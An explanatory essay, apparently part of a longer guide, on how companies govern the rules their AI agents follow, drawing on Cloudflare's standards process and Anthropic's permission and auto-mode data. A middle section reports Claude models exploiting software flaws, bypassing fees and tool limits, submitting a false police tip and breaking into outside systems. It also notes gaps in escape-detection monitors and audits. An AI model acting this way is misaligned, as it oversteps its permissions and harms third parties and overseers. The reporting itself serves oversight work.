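It isn't obvious who at the shop should publish the correction to the $500 note. The support worker who spotted the mistake knows what the agents told customers, and an engineer can confirm what the payment interface accepts, but neither of them decides when a customer should get store credit instead of money. With a dozen rules and a few colleagues, the shop can settle this by asking around. Large companies need another method, and Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has published the fullest account of one.

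### How Cloudflare makes a standard

Cloudflare used to keep its engineering guidance in formal documents, repository files, chat threads and people's heads. Reimann, in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, reports that engineers who found an answer couldn't always tell whether it was current, authoritative or meant for their situation. In 2026 the company replaced all this with the Cloudflare Codex, a set of more than 60 standards that both people and agents read. (It has nothing to do with OpenAI's coding agent of the same name.)

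A standard goes through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** Any employee who has an interest in the subject and knows it well can propose a standard, in the same way as a change to code.
2. **Review.** Several rounds of comments follow, each from a wider group.
3. **Approval.** Every standard belongs to a domain, such as security, reliability or the Rust programming language. The domain's owner gives the final approval and answers for the quality and consistency of everything in it.
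4. **Extraction.** An agent pulls the individual requirements out of the document and puts them in a structured file.
5. **Advice.** Review agents can now flag work that breaks the standard, but they can't block it.
6. **Enforcement.** A separate decision moves the standard from "approved" to "enforced", and from then on a breach can stop a change from going in.

Each requirement uses SHOULD or MUST with the meanings they have had in internet standards since 1997. MUST allows no exceptions, while SHOULD allows them for a good reason. Only a MUST in an enforced standard can block. Each requirement also has an identifier, such as "api-schemas-must-be-documented-in-openapi-spec", that stays the same when the owner revises the document, so Cloudflare can track the requirement across systems and record exceptions to it.

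According to Reimann, the gap between approval and enforcement gives teams time to absorb a new requirement. The gap could also serve as a trial. If the shop ran its payment check in advisory mode for a week, it would see how many legitimate refunds the check would have stopped. But wrong payments would also go through that week, so for a failure this expensive the shop should enforce the check from the first day and have a person handle the false alarms.

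The extraction step needs more scrutiny than Reimann gives it. The owner approves a document, but the review agents mostly work from statements extracted from it and open the full text only when they need more context. Extraction could drop a condition such as the refund rule's *Unless* field. The shop can avoid this by having the approver sign off on the exact text that agents will load.

### What Cloudflare's numbers leave out

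Reimann gives these figures as of August 2026:

| Review agent | Work reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code | No total given | Almost 230,000 violations flagged, almost 16,000 approvals withheld |
| Technical designs | Almost 600 designs, in over 3,200 runs | 6% of findings critical, 65% major, 29% minor |
| Incident reports | Over 200 reports | Gaps such as missing follow-up actions and incomplete timelines |

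About 7% of the flagged violations led to a withheld approval. The rest were advice, and Reimann doesn't report how often engineers took it. Reimann also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which is the number a company would most want to know before copying the design. When people checked the violations flagged by Sharma's ContextCov, about one in six was wrong. The same error rate at Cloudflare would mean some 2,700 changes were held up for no reason, though the two systems are quite different, so this estimate gives only a rough sense of scale.

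The figures also don't show that Cloudflare has fewer incidents than before. The number of violations depends on how many standards exist and how much code people and agents write, so it could rise even as the code improves.

The link from incidents to standards is the least documented part. The incident agent checks whether a report explains what happened, names the contributing factors, describes the resolution and proposes meaningful follow-up. This review is mandatory for high-severity incidents, and a report isn't complete until its authors have dealt with every finding. Such incidents are a small minority, because 93% of the reports concerned incidents that were low-impact, internal or declared as a precaution. InfoQ infers in *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards Into an AI-Enforced Control System* that incidents "can feed back into the standards themselves". Reimann describes no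 route from a follow-up action to a new standard, so presumably an engineer has to write a proposal in the usual way.

People can easily skip that step once the outage is over. AWS recommends tying reviews to the knowledge base, so that a new kind of failure gets an entry in the week someone diagnoses it. The shop could also keep each review open until it links to a proposed rule or explains in a sentence why no rule is needed.

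### Who may change what

In *How we're rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS*, Rhea, the company's chief information officer, recalls a salesperson who had designed an application with AI and asked for administrator rights and production access to about a dozen company systems to make it work. Rhea and the chief technology officer then drew up ground rules. People are responsible for what their agents produce, and when someone leaves, their manager inherits the agents. An agent never has more access than the person using it, and if an employee shares an agent with a colleague, the colleague's own permissions apply.

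These are good rules for data, but they aren't enough for a rule store. If the head of payments may approve refund rules, an agent working for them would inherit that right and could approve a rule it had written itself. The shop should leave approval out of the rights agents inherit.

It could divide the rest like this:

| Action | Who may do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add a record of a failure | Any agent or employee | Extra records cost little, and reviewers need the evidence |
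| Edit an old record | Nobody, except to remove personal data | A correction can go in a new record |
| Draft a rule | Any agent or employee | A draft affects no one until somebody approves it |
| Approve a rule | A member of the payments team who didn't write it | The author is likely to miss the same exception twice |
| Turn advice into blocking | The payments and support teams together | Support staff deal with the customers whom a false alarm delays |
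| Pause refunds | Any employee | A needless pause costs hours, and a wrong payment may never come back |
| Restart refunds | The payments team | Someone has to confirm the fix first |

The first two rows need some engineering, because an agent with read-write access to a memory store can edit and delete as well as add. To limit agents to adding, the shop can give them read access and a small tool that appends a record, with the harness filling in the author and time.

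The owner of a rule should be a team or a role, because a person may leave. The approver answers for the check before publication, and the owner answers for keeping the rule correct afterwards, including when the payment company switches to dollars. In a blameless review, answering for a rule means explaining the decision and repairing the damage.

### When approval becomes a habit

Human approval is a safeguard only if the person reads the request. Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs many commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that they accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

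Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

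Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions and blocks the risky ones. The results make it possible to work out what a person adds:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Auto mode and a tester together would have stopped 943, so the tester added about half a percentage point for this kind of routine prompt.

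Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default, and paid testers in a practice environment have less to lose than developers working on their own code. An earlier version of the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite shared history. A reviewing model could similarly mistake a message from the head of payments saying "please fix the refund rule" for approval of whatever wording the agent writes.

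People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of its individual actions. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, but it suggests asking for fewer approvals and covering more in each. The shop sends about 100 refunds a day and might change five rules a month. Code can compare every payment with the approved amount, so a person has time to read the five rule changes properly. The approver should see the old and new text side by side, the trace of the incident and the test results.

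The shop can also test its approvers the way Anthropic did. Occasionally, someone submits a draft with a known fault, such as "multiply refund amounts by 100" with no exception, and the system discards it whatever the approver decides. The approvers should know about this practice. If they let most of the faulty drafts through, the approval step adds little and the shop should rely more on tests.

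### Exceptions, expiry dates and appeals

People who tire of approving things also create permanent exceptions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed every command that runs a given programming language, such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. While running, auto mode now ignores the broadest exception rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the review.

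An exception should therefore include the rule's identifier, the reason, the name of the person who granted it and an expiry date. Suppose the shop lets its agents send refunds without the payment check for one weekend while the check is under repair. If nobody renews the exception, the check should resume automatically on Monday.

Rules need the opposite default, and an expiry date should start a review while the rule stays in force until someone has decided. If the refund rule simply expired after six months, the agents would go back to sending 40 for a $40 refund. Fixed dates are also too slow to be the main safeguard. AWS recommends a quarterly audit, but if the payment company changed its unit the day after one, the shop could send about 9,000 refunds in the wrong unit before the next. The events listed in the rule's record, such as a new interface version, should trigger a review first,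 and the quarterly audit can catch what they miss.

A blocked agent needs a way to object, because checks will sometimes be wrong. In Claude Code's auto mode, a refused agent can look for a safer way to do the job or ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. The shop could let a refund agent correct its amount once and, after a second refusal, send the case to the payments team with the customer's message and both figures attached. The agent shouldn't be able to decide its own appeal or send the payment by another route while it waits.

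The rule's record should include the results of these appeals. If the payments team overturns 5 of the next 20 refusals, at least a quarter of those refusals were false alarms, and the owner should narrow the check or turn it back into advice. Appeals can't reveal wrong payments that the check let through, because nobody objects to those.

### How Anthropic responded to its own incidents

An owner sometimes has to choose between a narrow rule about the last incident and a broad restriction, as Anthropic had to in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude had taken. The narrow rules in the table are illustrations, not Anthropic's proposals.

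| What Claude did | A narrow rule | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Don't exploit software flaws | A server that accepts harmful commands without any flaw |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Don't submit forms on real websites | An email to the same organisation |
| Got around a token or fee to reach data | Don't bypass tokens or fees | Other limits, such as a cap on downloads |
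| Used link shorteners to get around limits in its web tool | Don't use link shorteners | Other services that redirect |

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cases it reported in July and September, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems.

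The best-known case is a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was visiting randomly selected web pages, making up example tasks for each one and carrying them out. It submitted the tip through a Philadelphia police page. The police responded that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, says the tip was discovered about two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The shop handles roughly 8,000 refunds in that time.

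Anthropic then switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the restriction lasts until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. It also says that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and automatic checks.

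The broad restriction makes sense because in most of the cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent with this habit might work around a written rule too. An agent without a connection can't submit any form, even one that nobody foresaw.

Automatic checks can also be too narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, deployed after the earlier break-ins, that checks whether a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might well have missed the murder tip, because an agent whose job is to visit web pages is supposed to be online.

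The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has made a similar change. It used to enable internet access by default in its cyber tests. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access is no longer the default.

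A laboratory can do this more easily than the shop can, because no customer is left waiting when an evaluation loses its connection. But the laboratory then can't see how the model would behave with internet access, which is where these problems appeared. The shop's equivalent would be to stop all agent refunds, which is reasonable for a day or two while someone works on a check. After that, the shop needs a restriction that still lets agents pay people the right amount.

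### Auditing the rules and their results

Anthropic's search for earlier incidents also shows how audits can miss things. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have been online, and found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

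The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The original search had relied on the staff's belief about which tests were online, and preparing for an outsider exposed the mistake. One case can't show how often this happens, but it is a good argument for having someone other than the rule's owner decide what to audit.

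The shop's auditor could take a random sample of payments and trace each one back from the amount that left the bank account to the run that sent it, the version of the rule that the run had loaded, the person who approved that version and the incident that prompted it. If any of these can't be found, the records have a gap, even if the payment was right. A sample of 30 payments is enough to test the records but too small to measure how well the rule works. The auditor should also sample the exceptions and any approvals given within seconds.

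The counts in *Always-On Agents* give an idea of how little research there is on this side of agent memory. The survey sorted 435 works by the stages of memory they deal with, and one work can count under several:

| Stage | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

Only 72 of the surveyed works (17%) deal with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. None reports how often a system recovers after its memory goes bad, or what the recovery costs. The survey presents its counts as estimates, not a census. Its search deliberately targeted work on governance, so the true share of such work in the field may be smaller. The gap is closing in the survey's collection, where works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% of the 2023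 total to 46% of the 2026 total.

The survey also names properties an auditor could check. For example, a deletion should reach everything derived from the deleted record, and provenance should survive when a system rewrites an entry. The shop can test the first property by deleting a dummy note and searching for its contents a week later.

### Duties from outside the company

Laws and standards contain few direct instructions for the shop about rule files. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties, but they apply mainly to suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. They probably wouldn't apply to a refund agent.

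Article 17 requires these suppliers to have a documented quality management system. It must include procedures for managing changes to the AI system and keeping records, and set out who is responsible for what. Article 72 requires them to monitor how the system performs once it is in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days of learning of them, and then to investigate and take corrective action. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline runs from when the supplier learns of the incident, so a supplier that takes two months to notice one could still meet it.

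The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A supplier should check which date is now in force before planning.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is voluntary, although a customer may demand it in a contract. Its clause on corrective action comes closest to the work described here. The clause requires a company that finds a failure to deal with it, look for the cause, check whether the same problem exists elsewhere, act on the findings, and review whether the action worked. For the refund incident, that would mean looking for other tools that take cents and replaying the old failure with the new rule.

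None of these duties is specifically about rule files or memory stores, so how far they reach is partly a matter of interpretation:

| Duty | Who it binds | Does it reach rule files and memory stores? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 17 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Probably, if a change to the text changes how the system behaves |
| AI Act, Article 72 | The same | Indirectly, since monitoring can show that a rule is doing harm |
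| AI Act, Article 73 | The same | Indirectly, since investigators need to know which version was in use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that adopt it | Yes, if the company includes them in its management system |

The first row matters most in practice. Suppose someone adds "prefer candidates with local experience" to a recruitment agent's rule file after a new employee quits. That line could change who gets an interview as much as a new model would. A supplier that tests and records every model update but lets anyone edit the rule file would find it hard to claim that it manages changes to the system. The Act also requires suppliers to keep the documentation of their quality management system for ten years. It isn't clear whether that includes every old version of a rule file, so a supplier whose memory store may delete versions after 30 days risks breaching the requirement.
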